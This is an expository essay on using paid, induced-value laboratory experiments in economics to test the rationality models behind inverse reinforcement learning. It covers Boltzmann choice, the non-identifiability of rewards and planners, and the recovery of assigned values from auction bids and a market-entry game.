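# Experiments that pay people to pursue a known reward, as tests of reward inference

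## Paid goals and the problem of inferring rewards

An induced-value experiment is a laboratory study in which the researcher decides how much each outcome is worth to each participant and pays them accordingly. Economists have run such experiments since at least the early 1960s, mostly to test theories of markets, auctions and bargaining. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what people want from what they do. Every such method needs an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions, including their mistakes. That assumption is very hard to check for ordinary wants, because nobody has an independent record of them. In an induced-value experiment, the payment schedule provides that record. A researcher can therefore run an inference method on the participants' behaviour alone and compare its output with what they stood to earn.

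### A market with assigned values

In one of these markets, the experimenter hands a buyer a card marked $3.50, the sum she will receive if she acquires one unit of a commodity that has no other use. She earns 50 cents if she buys at $3.00, loses 10 cents if she buys at $3.60, and earns nothing if she never buys. A seller holds a card with a cost on it and earns the price minus that cost. The payoff scheme is the announced rule that turns actions into money. The unit's induced value to this buyer is $3.50, the worth it has to her because the experimenter pays a stated amount for it. Her own values (economists also say "homegrown values") are the things she cares about without being paid to.

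Vernon Smith, who received a Nobel Prize in 2002 for this line of work, set out the theory in *Experimental economics* (1976). *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) gives the central algebra for a buyer who can take several units. Suppose the experimenter pays her R(q) for q units and the market price is p. Her utility is U(R(q) − pq), where U describes how she values money and is unknown to the experimenter. If U always rises with money, the quantity that maximises her utility also maximises R(q) − pq. At that quantity, the payment for one more unit equals the price. The experimenter can therefore work out her demand curve from R without knowing anything else about U.

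Smith used this in two markets, with 27 and 47 participants, where he dealt the buyers new and higher cards from one trading period to the next. Kenneth Arrow had derived, from a simple model of price adjustment, that prices in a market with steadily growing demand should stay below the level that would clear it. In the fifth period of the smaller market, the clearing price was $3.00, and only one contract was below it. Smith could calculate the clearing price from the cards he had dealt. An economist with only the trading record of an ordinary market would have had to estimate demand first, using a model of how buyers behave, so the test would have been partly a test of that model.

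### What has to hold for the payment to fix the goal

The usual list of conditions comes from Smith's 1982 article *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science*. In their handbook chapter *Incentives*, Cox and Sadiraj trace all of the conditions except nonsatiation to the economist Louis Wilde.

Nonsatiation means that, between two options that differ only in how much money they bring, the participant always takes the one that brings more. It rules out people who have earned enough to stop caring about earning more, and it is one reason for paying in cash instead of points. Nonsatiation is a weak condition and gives the experimenter limited control. It determines how a person ranks guaranteed sums, but not how willing she is to gamble in an auction, where a bid may win or lose. That willingness depends on the curvature of U, which nonsatiation doesn't constrain.

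Saliency requires that a participant's payment depend on what she does, through a rule that she knows and understands. A flat fee for turning up does not meet this requirement because she gets it whatever she does, as Healy (2026) points out in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of graduate course slides. A generous payoff scheme also fails if she has misread it. Cox and Sadiraj warn that larger payments may not help somebody who is confidently mistaken about the task, since she sees no reason to reconsider.

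Dominance requires the payments to outweigh everything else a participant might care about in the task, such as effort, tedium or the fun of making a deal. In the markets with rising demand, Smith paid a 5-cent commission on every trade, on top of the profit, to cover the bother of trading. He conceded that this sidesteps the difficulty without resolving it. The experimenter sets the gross value of a trade but never observes how burdensome the trader finds it, so the net value is strictly indeterminate. A buyer who passes up a 2-cent profit may have made a mistake, or she may have judged that 2 cents was not worth the trouble.

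Experimenters keep each participant's earnings private so that generosity, envy and the wish to come first don't affect choices. Cox and Sadiraj describe a market in which every unit has the same value to every buyer and the same cost to every seller, but one side has more units to trade. Competitive theory predicts that the side with fewer units gets the whole gain from trade. Trading in such markets is highly efficient when values and costs are private, at least with small commissions. Publishing them impedes convergence to the competitive outcome, apparently because people object to the split. However, many predictions in game theory assume that players know each other's payoffs, and experimenters can't test those predictions while keeping payoffs private.

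Smith also made the separate and much more contestable claim that laboratory findings carry over to the world outside. Even inside the laboratory, the experimenter has to assume that the conditions hold. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, counts "the payoffs were adequate" and "the instructions were clear" among the auxiliary hypotheses that accompany any test. When participants depart from a theory, its defenders can blame either the theory or one of these hypotheses. Defenders of a model of human error can do the same when the model is tested on data from paid participants.

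### When money changes behaviour

Economists take the need for payment seriously. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, searched the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997 and found no published experiment that did not pay people by performance. They also reviewed 74 studies that had varied the level of pay, and the most common result was no effect on average performance. By Cox and Sadiraj's count of their review, pay improved mean performance in 22 studies, made no difference in 28 and worsened it in 9.

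Pay improved performance most on tasks where more effort improves results. In a study by Libby and Lipe, people who earned 10 cents an item, with a bonus for the top scorers, recalled 12.0 of 28 accounting controls, against 9.8 for people on a flat fee. When they only had to recognise the items on a list, the gap nearly closed (16.3 against 15.8). Pay made performance worse when trying harder led people to abandon a good rule. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave students a simple formula for predicting which of their peers had won honours, and told them that it was right 70% of the time and hard to beat. Unpaid students mostly followed it and got 66% right. Students who earned 10 cents a trial tended to rely on their own judgement and got 63%. In markets, bargaining and choices among gambles, higher pay seldom changed the average but often reduced the variation around it.

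Tasks with no right answer matter most for reward inference. People who dictate how to split a sum with a stranger keep more of it when the money is real. In one study, 31% of participants said they would buy a juicer, some chocolate or a calculator, and 9% did when they had to pay. A stranger case is a guessing game in which a red light comes on 60% of the time and another colour the rest. Betting on red every time earns the most, yet participants spread their bets, and higher pay moves them towards all red. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people find the task boring and give up some money for variety. They distinguish this from the effect of pay on effort, because effort changes how well somebody pursues a goal, whereas here the money displaces a goal that the experimenter did not supply. A single bet on the other colour could reflect either low effort or a wish for variety, and the bet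 alone does not show which.

Camerer and Hogarth's review is informal. They collected many of the studies as they came across them, counted results instead of pooling them, and invited readers to treat the review as an informed essay. A null result also does not show that participants ignored the money. People who volunteer for experiments tend to be keen already, so a payment may give them a definite target without making them try harder.

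### Behaviour alone does not reveal a reward

A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent is assumed to pursue a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. This is useful because someone who knows what drivers want from a route can recommend good routes on roads those drivers have never taken. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a Google Maps system that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

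To get from behaviour back to reward, the method needs a rationality model: an assumed rule by which a reward function produces behaviour, errors included. "People always do the best thing" is one such rule, and a single slip is enough to break it. The standard replacement is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value. For two options,

P(A) = exp(β·V(A)) / [exp(β·V(A)) + exp(β·V(B))],

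which is the same as 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[V(A) − V(B)])). The number β is the rationality coefficient. At zero the person tosses a coin, and as it grows she takes the better option almost every time. Where actions have later consequences, V covers the expected future reward as well as the immediate one.

In this model, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, which is plausible and fits the finding that higher pay reduces scatter. The model also implies that mistakes should disappear as the stakes grow, but the evidence for this is weaker. Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which people violated a theory of rational choice at low stakes, in favour of a well-specified behavioural alternative, and conformed to the theory at high stakes. Some of those violations, such as rejecting a stingy offer in bargaining, may express people's values rather than mistakes. Others look like systematic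 error, which the Boltzmann model handles worst. If somebody makes the same wrong turn every day, a method that assumes scattered noise will infer that she likes the detour. A mismatch between the assumed rationality model and the way people actually choose is called misspecification.

Learning the rationality model from the data together with the reward does not work, because behaviour cannot determine both. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the rationality model a planner, and write it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, which is a full account of what the person does in every situation. They assume that the observer knows π perfectly and must find a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. Every R belongs to some such pair, because there is always a planner that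 ignores its input and returns π. The proof takes one line, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial.

One would normally wave away a planner like that as a contrivance and pick the simplest explanation. Most of the paper goes into showing that this does not work either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that some absurd pairs are about as short as any pair can be:

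- a person who wants nothing and acts as she does anyway;
- a person whose reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and who pursues it flawlessly;
- a person with the negative of that reward, who flawlessly picks the worst action available.

Worse, flipping the signs of both the reward and the planner in any sensible pair leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description barely longer. A buyer who wants to lose money, but always makes the trades that are worst for that goal, trades exactly like a buyer who wants to earn it.

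The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the results hold for "reasonable" languages, a notion that nobody has defined precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments about how intricate human biases are. The sign flip is a serious problem even without that conjecture, because an assistant that settled on the flipped reward would work against the person it was meant to help. More observation would not necessarily help, since the observer in the proof already knows everything the person would do. The observer also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and these have to come from outside the data.

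A payoff scheme is an unusually well-supported assumption of this sort. The experimenter declares that the reward R is the money, and Smith's conditions give grounds for believing it. This leaves the planner p as the only unknown in p(R) = π. But a planner is a function over all possible rewards, and a paid session shows its output only for the rewards used in that session. Changing the payments reveals more of the planner, but no amount of paid data reveals how the same person pursues a reward that no payoff scheme set. Inferring that requires a transfer assumption, namely that a rationality model fitted to paid goals also holds when people pursue their own values.

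### One choice rate, many explanations

The problem arises even with two options. Suppose a person picks A over B 88% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, β·[V(A) − V(B)] = ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The data determine only this product. A could be worth 4 pence more to her than B, with β at 0.5 per penny. It could also be worth 2 pence more, with β at 1 per penny, in which case she prefers A half as strongly but her choices are twice as sensitive to value. B could even be worth 4 pence more than A, with β at −0.5 per penny. All three explanations fit her choices equally well.

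Which story is true can matter. Suppose an assistant could get A for her at an extra cost of 3 pence. It should do so if the first story is true, but not if the second is.

Now let an experimenter create the difference, by paying exactly 4 pence more for A than for B, with neither option worth anything otherwise. The value difference is 4 by construction, so β is 0.5 per penny and the ambiguity is gone. This rests on two provisos. Money has to be all the person wants here: if she also likes A's colour by a penny's worth, the true difference is 5 pence and β is 0.4. (Each penny must also count alike. U dropped out of Smith's algebra because his buyer never errs, but the error rate of a noisy chooser depends on how large the difference in U is. For sums this small the worry is slight.)

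The model's form must also be right, and one choice rate is not enough to check it. Suppose someone loses concentration in 24% of rounds and chooses between the two options at random, but otherwise always takes the better-paid option, A. She picks A in 76% plus 12% of rounds, or 88%, the same rate as a Boltzmann chooser with β of 0.5 when the difference in pay is 4 pence. If the experimenter doubles the difference to 8 pence, the Boltzmann chooser's rate should rise to about 98%, while hers stays at 88%. With unpaid options, the experimenter would not know that the difference in reward had doubled.

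### The same formula in economics

Economists' counterpart of IRL is structural estimation, which recovers values or costs from choices by assuming a model of choice. Dynamic discrete choice is the branch that deals with sequences of decisions. Economists use it mainly for counterfactual prediction, which means predicting behaviour under rules or payoffs that differ from those in the data. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been so high, and varied so little, that past data offer little direct evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish consumers want from cars under the existing tax, then computed what they would do under other taxes.

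Dynamic discrete choice models and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) derive the same choice formula from different assumptions. In dynamic discrete choice, the economists' version, a person always takes the option that is better at that moment, but each option's value includes a temporary shock that she sees and the researcher does not. If the shocks are independent draws from a type 1 extreme value distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, with scale σ, then the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution. The probability that she chooses A over B is then 1 / (1 + exp(−D/σ)), where D is the part of A's value minus B's that the researcher can model.

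Maximum-entropy IRL replaces the hidden shocks with a bonus for being unpredictable. The agent chooses a probability p of taking A and receives the expected reward plus σ times the entropy of its choice, H(p) = −p·ln(p) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. The agent maximises p·D + σ·H(p) by setting D = σ·ln(p/(1 − p)), so p = 1 / (1 + exp(−D/σ)), as in the hidden-shock model. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/σ. Rawat and Rust show that the two approaches also match in long sequences of decisions, where they yield the same recursive equation for the value of a state.

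The economist's model of car buyers and the engineer's model of drivers therefore share the ambiguity in the 88% example, since only the ratio of value to σ affects the choices. The same experiments can also test both models. If paid participants choose in a way that no value of β can fit, the result counts equally against both.

A good fit does not show why the person took B in the other 12% of rounds. On the economists' reading, a hidden shock made B better for her in those rounds. On the entropy reading, she has a taste for mixing. Rawat and Rust find such a taste hard to justify, although they note a derivation by Matejka and McKay in which the entropy term represents the effort of learning about the options. Researchers who use the Boltzmann model for human error would say that she slipped. An assistant should leave her alone if B was better for her and correct her if she slipped. Payment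 helps to separate these cases, because where dominance holds, taking 4 pence less is hard to explain as anything but a slip. Where dominance fails, as it seems to for the bored participants betting on coloured lights, a hidden shock could again explain the choice.

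## Recovering assigned values from auction bids

Economists use structural estimation to infer from auction bids how much bidders valued the goods. These estimates guide decisions such as how high a seller should set the minimum price. Bajari and Hortaçsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, tested such estimates on bids from laboratory auctions, where they could compare the estimates with the values assigned to bidders.

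The bids came from an experiment that Dyer, Kagel and Levin published in 1989. Three groups of six MBA students at the University of Houston each spent two hours bidding in 28 auctions. In every auction, the experimenters assigned each student a private value drawn uniformly from $0 to $30. These were first-price sealed-bid auctions, in which nobody sees the other bids and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. A student with a value of $25 who won with a bid of $20 earned $5, and the losers earned nothing.

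The students didn't know in advance whether they would face two rivals or five. For each value, they wrote down one bid for each case, and the experimenters tossed coins to decide which one counted. Bajari and Hortaçsu left out a third bid, which the students made for auctions where the number of rivals stayed unknown. Excluding the practice rounds, there are 414 bids for each size of auction.

### From a bid back to a value

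A bidder in a first-price auction has to bid less than her value to earn anything. Economists call this bid shading. How much she should shade depends on how the others bid, and the estimation method uses this relationship to infer her value from her bid.

Let N be the number of bidders and G(b) the share of all bids that are at or below b. Let g(b) be the density of bids at b, which is how fast G rises as b rises. If the rivals bid independently, each of the N − 1 rivals bids below b with probability G(b). A bidder with value v who bids b can then expect to earn

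(v − b) · G(b)^(N−1).

A slightly higher bid lowers her profit if she wins and raises her chance of winning. At the best bid the two effects cancel, so

(v − b) · (N − 1) · G(b)^(N−2) · g(b) = G(b)^(N−1).

Dividing both sides by (N − 1) · G(b)^(N−2) · g(b) and rearranging gives the inversion formula:

v = b + G(b) / [g(b) · (N − 1)].

The economist can estimate everything on the right side of the formula from bids. She counts the bids to get G, smooths them to get g, and calculates a value for each one. The formula assumes that each bidder is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average earnings, and that she responds in the best possible way to the bids her rivals actually make. Both assumptions hold in a risk-neutral Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

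In the Houston auctions with three bidders, the equilibrium rule is to bid two thirds of one's value. Bids would then be spread evenly between $0 and $20, so G(b) = b/20, g(b) = 1/20 and G/g = b. The formula becomes v = b + b/2, or 1.5b. A student with a value of $24 would bid $16, and the formula would return $24.

Suppose instead that everyone bids five sixths of their value. The bids are now spread evenly between $0 and $25, G/g is still b, and the formula still gives 1.5b. The student with a value of $24 bids $20, and the formula returns $30. Every estimate is 25% too high. The error can't be detected from the bids, because risk-neutral bidders with values of up to $37.50 would have bid the same amounts. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the general form of this problem, which here could cost a seller money.

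The most the formula can overestimate a value by shrinks as the number of bidders grows. When bids are spread evenly from zero, the formula estimates a bidder's value by adding half of her bid to the bid itself if there are three bidders, and a fifth if there are six. As long as nobody bids above her value, the estimate can therefore be at most 50% too high with three bidders and 20% too high with six.

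### The students bid too much

Grundl and Zhu (2019) reanalyzed the same data in *Robust Inference in First-Price Auctions* and found that 91% of the students' bids were above the equilibrium bid in auctions with three bidders, and 74% in auctions with six. The average distance from the equilibrium bid was $2.55 with three bidders and $0.94 with six. Nobody bid above their own value. Experimenters have seen bids above equilibrium since at least 1980 and call this the overbidding puzzle.

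The inversion formula went wrong in much the way the example suggests. With three bidders, it estimated that a substantial share of the values were between $30 and $40, although no student had a value above $30. With six bidders, the estimated distribution of values was not significantly different from the true one.

Bajari and Hortaçsu also report that the students shaded their bids by 30% on average with three bidders, while the formula implied shading of only 18%. The figures appear to be swapped, because for a given bid, a formula that overstates the value must also overstate the shading. The regressions in the same working paper also suggest this, since they show bids at about 81% of assigned values, or shading of about 19%.

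### Four models of the bidder

Bajari and Hortaçsu compared the risk-neutral model with three other models, one with risk aversion, one with learning, and one with random errors. They also tried a version of the risk-neutral model in which the bidders differ from one another. The table gives the average gap between the true and estimated distributions of values. They calculated it by taking the difference between the true and estimated shares of values below each dollar amount, then averaging these differences.

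| Model | Average gap, 3 bidders | Average gap, 6 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, all bidders alike | 10.7 points | 3.9 points |
| Risk-neutral, bidders differ | 3.1 points | 5.3 points |
| Risk-averse (degree of aversion assumed) | 1.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Learning from past bids | 13.2 points | 5.0 points |
| Logit errors | 11.8 points | 10.5 points |

The version that allows bidders to differ replaces the common G with a separate distribution G_j for each rival j. The formula becomes v = b + 1/S, where S is the sum of g_j(b)/G_j(b) over the rivals. Bajari and Hortaçsu found "quite by accident" that this brought the three-bidder estimates close to the truth. They had no firm explanation for the improvement, since the experimenters drew every student's values from the same distribution.

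This improvement may have little to do with letting bidders differ. If a rival always bids a fixed fraction of her value, g_j/G_j is 1/b whatever the fraction is, up to her highest possible bid. With two rivals, S is then 2/b and the formula returns 1.5b, as before. Yet for the reference student in the regressions, the estimated values are about 1.22 times the bids with three bidders and 1.21 times with six. A factor of 1.2 is correct for five rivals, so the calculation for three bidders may have summed over all five other students in the session instead of two. This is an inference from the reported coefficients, and the working paper does not confirm it or rule it out.

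**Risk aversion.** A risk-averse bidder gives up some profit for a better chance of winning. In the usual model, she values a profit of x at x^θ, where θ = 1 is risk neutrality and a lower θ means more aversion. If all bidders have the same θ, the inversion formula becomes v = b + θ·G(b)/[g(b)·(N − 1)]. With θ = 0.5, the bid of $20 in the earlier example implies a value of $25, much closer to the true $24. At this θ, the model also predicts bids of 80% of value with three bidders and 91% with six, and the students bid about 81% and 88%.

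θ is hard to estimate from bids. Bajari and Hortaçsu compared two bidders at the same percentile of their own bids. Since everyone draws values from the same distribution, the two bids should reflect the same value, and any difference between them should come from θ. The results were erratic. In two of the three sessions, the estimates of 1 − θ were mostly above 1 and went as high as 4.2. An estimate above 1 makes θ negative, which puts a bidder's value below her own bid in the formula. So they set everyone's θ to 0.5, a typical figure from earlier experiments. The good scores in the table therefore depend on a number that other researchers obtained using assigned values.

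Even when the assigned values were known, the model did not fit perfectly. Most students appeared considerably less risk-averse against five rivals than against two, which a fixed θ does not allow.

After each auction the experimenters wrote all the bids and values on a blackboard. The learning model assumes that the students use the bids they have seen so far to estimate their chance of winning. The values recovered with this model were too low with three bidders and too high with six. The students reacted less strongly to the history of their own session than the model requires.

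**Logit errors.** This model, which economists call quantal response equilibrium, applies the Boltzmann formula to the expected profit from each bid and assumes that each bidder takes account of the others' errors. The risk-neutral model can already explain the bids from a single size of auction without any errors, so those bids alone are not enough to estimate how noisy the bidders are. Bajari and Hortaçsu therefore assumed that values are evenly spread over some interval and that the interval is the same for both sizes of auction.

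The estimates were still poor. With three bidders, the estimated top of the interval was $38 instead of $30. With six, the estimated bottom was $8.44 instead of $0. The second error arose because the model predicts that students with low values choose among low bids nearly at random. A student with a value of $5 has almost no chance against five rivals, so every low bid is worth about the same to her. Real students with low values bid sensibly anyway. Bajari and Hortaçsu add that errors should have been larger with six bidders, where less money was at stake, but they were not.

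A model that describes well how people pursue a known reward can still fail to infer that reward from their behavior. The logit model has a good record of describing bids. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey found in 2002 that logit errors combined with risk aversion explained overbidding well, but they fitted the model using the assigned values. When Bajari and Hortaçsu tried to fit the same combination without those values, the fit was extremely poor.

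### The verdict changed in print

The working paper favoured the risk-neutral model in which bidders differ, chiefly because that model did not need an outside figure for θ, and concluded that the "rational" models had performed better than the "behavioural" ones. The version published under the same title in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Bajari and Hortaçsu (2005), instead prefers the model with risk aversion, which its abstract singles out as able to generate reasonable estimates of bidders' values.

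The 2003 results suggest why. Risk aversion already had the smallest average gap in both sizes of auction, and the main objection was that θ had to come from elsewhere. If all bidders share one θ, the two sizes of auction can supply it. At any given percentile the same value lies behind both bids, so when bids are spread evenly from zero,

b₃ · (1 + θ/2) = b₆ · (1 + θ/5),

where b₃ and b₆ are the bids against two and five rivals. With θ = 0.5, a student with a value of $24 bids $19.20 and $21.82. Only θ = 0.5 turns both bids back into the same value. The doubt about the number of rivals would also weaken the case for the earlier favourite.

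A second experiment supports the later verdict. In *Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?*, Chernomaz and Yoshimoto (2014) had Ohio State undergraduates bid in auctions in groups of three, with values of up to $18.75. In each round the students first bid separately. Then two of them formed a pair and each bid on the higher of their two values, while the third kept her original value. By comparing the two stages, the researchers could estimate attitudes to risk as well as values. The risk-neutral model overestimated the values, and allowing for risk aversion made the estimates much more accurate. With the more flexible risk-averse models, a statistical test could not distinguish the estimated values from the assigned ones.

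Both approaches rely on a change in the rules that does not affect bidders' values. An experimenter can guarantee this, but researchers studying an ordinary market have to assume it, since an auction with more bidders may have attracted them by offering better goods.

### Risk, pleasure and lottery tickets

A model with risk aversion can recover values well even if risk aversion is not why people overbid. Cox, Smith and Walker proposed risk aversion as the explanation in the 1980s. Harrison objected in 1989 that bidders lose so little by overbidding that they have no strong reason to avoid it. In the Houston data, students lost an average of 36 cents per auction by departing from the equilibrium bid when there were three bidders, and 5 cents when there were six. The dispute took up much of an issue of the *American Economic Review* in 1992, and Grundl and Zhu report that researchers still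 have not agreed on an explanation.

Another possible explanation is that people like to win. Bajari and Hortaçsu mention this as a possible reason why some students bid so aggressively, especially one who bid about 90% of his value. Their estimate of his values was 1.23 times the values he was assigned. If he enjoyed winning that much, the estimate is arguably right and his assigned value is an incomplete record of what he wanted, which is a failure of what Smith calls dominance. If he was careless, the estimate is wrong. Bajari and Hortaçsu say that the experiment cannot distinguish between enjoyment of winning and carelessness.

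Risk aversion, at least, is something an experimenter can try to remove. The trick is to pay in lottery tickets. Suppose each dollar of profit in the auction becomes one percentage point of chance at a single $100 prize. A student with a chance p of the prize has expected utility

p · U($100) + (1 − p) · U($0) = U($0) + p · [U($100) − U($0)].

This rises linearly with p, whatever the shape of U. She should therefore maximise her expected number of tickets, just as a risk-neutral bidder maximises expected money. If her value is 24 tickets and her two rivals reason the same way, she should bid 16. Any remaining overbidding would need a cause other than risk aversion, such as error or the pleasure of winning.

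Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-Theoretic Models and the Role of Information in Bargaining*, used payment of this kind to test bargaining theory without measuring anyone's attitude to risk. The method works only if people weigh probabilities as expected utility theory says they should, which is itself an assumption about rationality. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999), in *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior, but Binary Lotteries Do Even Worse*, tested the method by paying one group in tickets and another in money for choosing between gambles and pricing them. Neither group behaved as if risk neutral, and the group paid in tickets deviated further.

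Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013) reported more favourable results for ticket payments in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*. They tested the payments in simple choices between gambles and found that they moved people significantly towards risk neutrality. But people may not have become fully risk neutral, and bidding in an auction is harder than choosing between two gambles. Ticket payments therefore make risk aversion a less likely explanation of overbidding but don't rule it out.

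### Estimating values from regret

Equilibrium is a demanding assumption. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested a method that assumes only that people who bid repeatedly end up doing about as well as they would have with the best fixed bid, chosen in hindsight. The shortfall from that benchmark is called regret. The method estimates a bidder's value by calculating how much regret her bids would have caused her at each possible value and picking the value with the least.

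The test used a simulated market for search advertising. In each of 24 sessions, five people competed for five advertising positions, with one auction per second for 25 minutes. The experimenters assigned the five players values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click. The players could change their bids at any time, and did so more and more often as the session went on. They did not settle into an equilibrium.

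Half the sessions used the VCG payment rule, a relative of the second-price auction. Bidding one's true value is always best under VCG, so the obvious estimate of a player's value is their average bid. This estimate and the regret method both had an error of 23.4%, measured as the root mean square of the players' percentage errors. The other sessions used the GSP rule, which is common among search engines and under which the best bid depends on how others bid. In these sessions the regret method had an error of 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods based on equilibrium or best responses. Only the difference between 25.5% and 30.6% was statistically significant.

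These errors are large for such a narrow range of values. Ignoring the bids and guessing 33 coins for every player would have given an error of about 31% on the same measure. Choosing that guess would have required knowing the range, which the methods did not use, but the comparison shows how little information some of them extracted from 750 auctions per player.

The errors also varied with the player's assigned value. Under VCG, the error was around 40% for players with the lowest value and around 13% for those with the highest. Low-value players bid too much and lost more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while high-value players lost less than 6%. Since the experimenters assigned the values at random, differences in education or ability cannot explain this. Nisan and Noti suggest that players who ought to keep losing get frustrated and keep trying to win. A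 method that infers values from these bids without correcting for this will overestimate how much low-value players want what they are bidding for.

Under GSP, the regret method estimated the values of bottom-ranked players at 137% of their true values on average, and dividing by 1.37 made the estimates much better. But the correction came from the assigned values of the same players, so Nisan and Noti treat the improvement as an upper limit. Averaging over all possible values, with more weight on those with less regret, also reduced the error and doesn't require knowing any assigned values.

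They developed the idea in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), which assumes that the less regret a sequence of actions has, the more likely people are to produce it. The method was consistently more precise than the equilibrium methods, both on the advertising data and on a set of simple two-player games. It resembles the logit model that did so badly in the first-price auctions, since both make costly behaviour less likely without excluding it, but quantal regret applies this to a whole history of play rather than to each bid.

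### Settling for a range

Grundl and Zhu draw a different conclusion from the overbidding dispute. If nobody knows which model is right, one can assume only what the experiments agree on. Their preferred version needs two assumptions: people bid at least as much as a risk-neutral bidder would in response to the same rivals, and they never bid more than their value. A value must then lie between the bid itself and the figure from the inversion formula:

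b ≤ v ≤ b + G(b) / [g(b) · (N − 1)].

In the earlier example, the student with a value of $24 bids $20 against two rivals. That bid implies a value between $20 and $30, and the upper limit is the standard estimate. This range allows for risk aversion and many other explanations for overbidding, which can differ between bidders.

The drawback is a wide range, but auctions of different sizes can narrow it. Suppose the same student bids $21 against five rivals. The formula then adds only a fifth of her bid, so her value lies between $21 and $25.20. If the distribution of values is the same in both sizes of auction, the economist can keep the tighter limit on each side.

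Some bids violate the assumption of overbidding. In the Houston data, 8% of bids in auctions with three bidders and 28% in auctions with six were below the risk-neutral best response. In the three-bidder auctions, most of these underbids came from students with low values. Grundl and Zhu still found that their limits on the overall distribution of values were valid in these data, but the true value of any individual student who underbid lies above the supposed upper limit.

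A range may be enough for a seller. Grundl and Zhu add an assumption about how bidders would respond to a minimum price, and derive limits on the profit from each possible one. The standard risk-neutral estimate is then the upper limit, so a seller who relies on it is planning for the best case.

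## Recovering payoffs in a market-entry game

A seller who wants to set a minimum price has to predict how bidders would behave under a rule they have not yet faced. Most of the auction tests stopped short of such predictions and only compared the estimated values with the assigned ones. Salz and Vespa (2020), in *Estimating dynamic games of oligopolistic competition*, went further, using a game in which each decision affects later ones. Salz and Vespa (2019), a working paper with the same title, gives the detailed results. The test has four steps:

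1. Participants play a game with payoffs that the researchers have set.
2. The researchers estimate those payoffs from the participants' decisions, as if they did not know them.
3. They compare the estimates with the true payoffs.
4. They use the estimates to predict how people would play under different payoffs, then run that version of the game with other participants.

The fourth step requires more than a good fit. Models that fit equally well can make different predictions about what happens when the rules change, as the Boltzmann chooser and the distracted chooser did once the difference in pay doubled. New payoffs can also change how people play. Firms that have little to gain from colluding may start to collude when the gain grows, and an economist who has only seen them compete would not expect it. In the laboratory, researchers can run the game under the new rules, whereas in an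 ordinary market those rules may never come into force, or may arrive along with other changes.

### Two firms and a market

Each participant ran a firm that was either in or out of a market, and had one other participant as a rival. When both firms were in the market, each chose a low or a high quantity. In one version of the game, they earned 85 points each if both chose low and 50 each if both chose high. If they chose differently, the firm with the high quantity earned 110 and the other earned 25. A firm that had the market to itself earned 110, and a firm outside it earned 60.

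Each firm then decided whether to be in the market in the next round. A firm in the market saw an exit payment, drawn at random between 0 and 100 points, and could take it and leave. A firm outside saw an entry fee of 15 points plus a random amount between 0 and 100, and could pay it and enter. Neither firm saw the other's draw. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

The payoffs depend on three numbers, in units of 100 points. A is what a firm gains by switching from the low quantity to the high one, B is what it loses when its rival makes the same switch, and C is the fixed part of the entry fee. Salz and Vespa kept B at 0.60 and C at 0.15, and ran three versions of the game, with A at 0.05, 0.25 and 0.40. The payoffs above are for an A of 0.25. About 250 students at UC Santa Barbara each took part in one version. They played 16 games, with a new random partner each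 time, and earned about $19 each.

Economists who study such markets usually assume that firms follow Markov strategies. A firm with a Markov strategy bases each choice only on who is currently in the market and the payment currently on offer. If both firms use such strategies and neither could do better by changing its own, they are in a Markov-perfect equilibrium.

Firms can collude on quantities only if they remember past rounds. When A is 0.25, the high quantity earns a firm 25 points more than the low one, whatever its rival does, so the only reason to choose low is to avoid later retaliation. Markov players ignore the past and cannot retaliate, so two of them will both choose high. Two players with memories can tacitly agree to choose low until one of them chooses high, and to choose high from then on. With an 80% chance of another round, this threat is strong enough to sustain collusion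 when A is 0.05 or 0.25, but not when it is 0.40. Colluding firms can expect to earn 76% more than competing ones when A is 0.25, and 451% more when A is 0.05.

Salz and Vespa also ran each version without the quantity choice. Whenever both firms were in the market, each automatically received the payoff it would have earned if both had chosen the high quantity. Nobody could collude in these versions, so any errors in the estimates must have had a cause other than collusion.

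### From entry and exit to payoffs

The estimation method uses only the record of which firms were in the market in each round. For each of the four combinations of a firm being in or out and its rival being in or out, it calculates how often the firm was in the market one round later. It then searches for values of A, B and C at which a firm would do best by following these four frequencies if it expects its rival to do the same. Because the method fits three unknowns to only four frequencies, a good fit is fairly easy to achieve.

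The random payments are the hidden shocks of a dynamic discrete choice model. Economists usually have to guess how such shocks are distributed, but in this game the shocks are real money, and the researcher knows their range and the chance of another round. Knowing the range in money also fixes the scale of the payoffs, which the Boltzmann formula does not determine.

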